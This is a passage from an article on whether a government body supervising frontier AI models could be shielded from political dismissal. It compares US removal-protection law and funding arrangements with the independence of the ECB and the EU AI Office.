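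A promise of this kind works best when breaking it quickly and visibly harms the government. If a president tried to take over the Fed, investors might sell government bonds within minutes, and the government would have to pay more to borrow. But firing an AI commissioner who had delayed a popular model might even push technology shares up. Trump also recently fired two FTC commissioners despite their statutory protection, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

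A written regulation would be somewhat stronger. In 1973 the attorney general issued one that allowed Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, to be fired only for "extraordinary improprieties". President Nixon had him fired that October, and a federal judge later ruled the firing illegal because the regulation was still in force at the time. But the administration revoked the regulation within days of the firing, and a future president could revoke a similar one before firing the commissioner. After Slaughter, a court might also refuse to enforce such a regulation.

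### What Congress could still protect

Congress can protect an agency's work even if it can't protect the agency's leaders from being fired. A legal duty to test every new frontier model, for example, would bind whoever replaced the commissioners. Congress could also fund the agency outside the annual budget. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Fed. Such funding protects an agency from Congress more than from the president, who can fire the bureau's director at will.

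Protecting the staff, as the Wharton professors propose, may be harder than it was in May. The Lawfare article notes that the Slaughter majority did not address whether its reasoning applies to ordinary civil servants, and that some of its language could apply to them. Cook's case shows why it matters who controls a supervisor's files. The accusation against her came from an agency that had obtained her mortgage documents, and the president can dismiss that agency's director at will. An AI supervisor under the same control would hold far more sensitive information about companies, some of which might have quarrelled with the president.

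A body that only investigated and reported might qualify for real independence. In Slaughter, Roberts distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which the Court has treated as an aid to Congress. If the body qualified, the White House could not dismiss its members for examining a frontier model and publishing what they found. But Thomas counts the power to examine private records as executive, so even such a body might not qualify. If a developer refused to cooperate, the body would probably have to ask the Justice Department to go to court.

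Decisions to halt a model could go to federal judges, who have life tenure. A judge can't follow a company from month to month as an examiner does, but could decide whether the evidence justified a halt. States have more freedom to make a supervisor independent, because the president can't fire state officials. California could appoint an AI board for fixed terms, though Congress could override the laws it enforced.

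### Independence in the European Union

The European Central Bank (ECB) has stronger legal protection than the Fed. Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the ECB's decision-makers to take instructions from governments or other EU institutions. Congress could end the Fed's independence with an ordinary law, but changing the treaty requires every member state to agree.

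The ECB has also supervised the eurozone's largest banks directly since November 2014. The 2013 regulation that gave it this job requires its supervisors to act independently, forbids them to take instructions, and separates their work from monetary policy. A bank supervisor in Europe can therefore have a central bank's independence, although the ECB's supervisors answer more closely to the European Parliament than its interest rate setters do.

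AI supervision has no such protection. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce many of its rules to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but the European Commission enforces the rules for the most powerful models through its AI Office, one of its own departments. Commissioners may not take instructions from governments either, but the Commission also proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements, and the European Parliament can dismiss it.

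The European Commission's roles as regulator and trade negotiator can conflict. In September 2025 it reportedly delayed a €2.95 billion fine on Google for several days because its trade commissioner worried about relations with the United States. If the AI Office wanted to withdraw an American model during a tariff dispute, it could face the same pressure from within the Commission.

The EU could not easily solve this by giving the job to the ECB, because the treaty lets the ECB supervise only banks and certain other financial firms. A separate agency would be constrained by a 1958 court ruling that limits how much discretion EU institutions can hand to other bodies. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, works within that limit. Its plan for resolving a bank takes effect only if the Commission and the member states' ministers do not block it within 24 hours.
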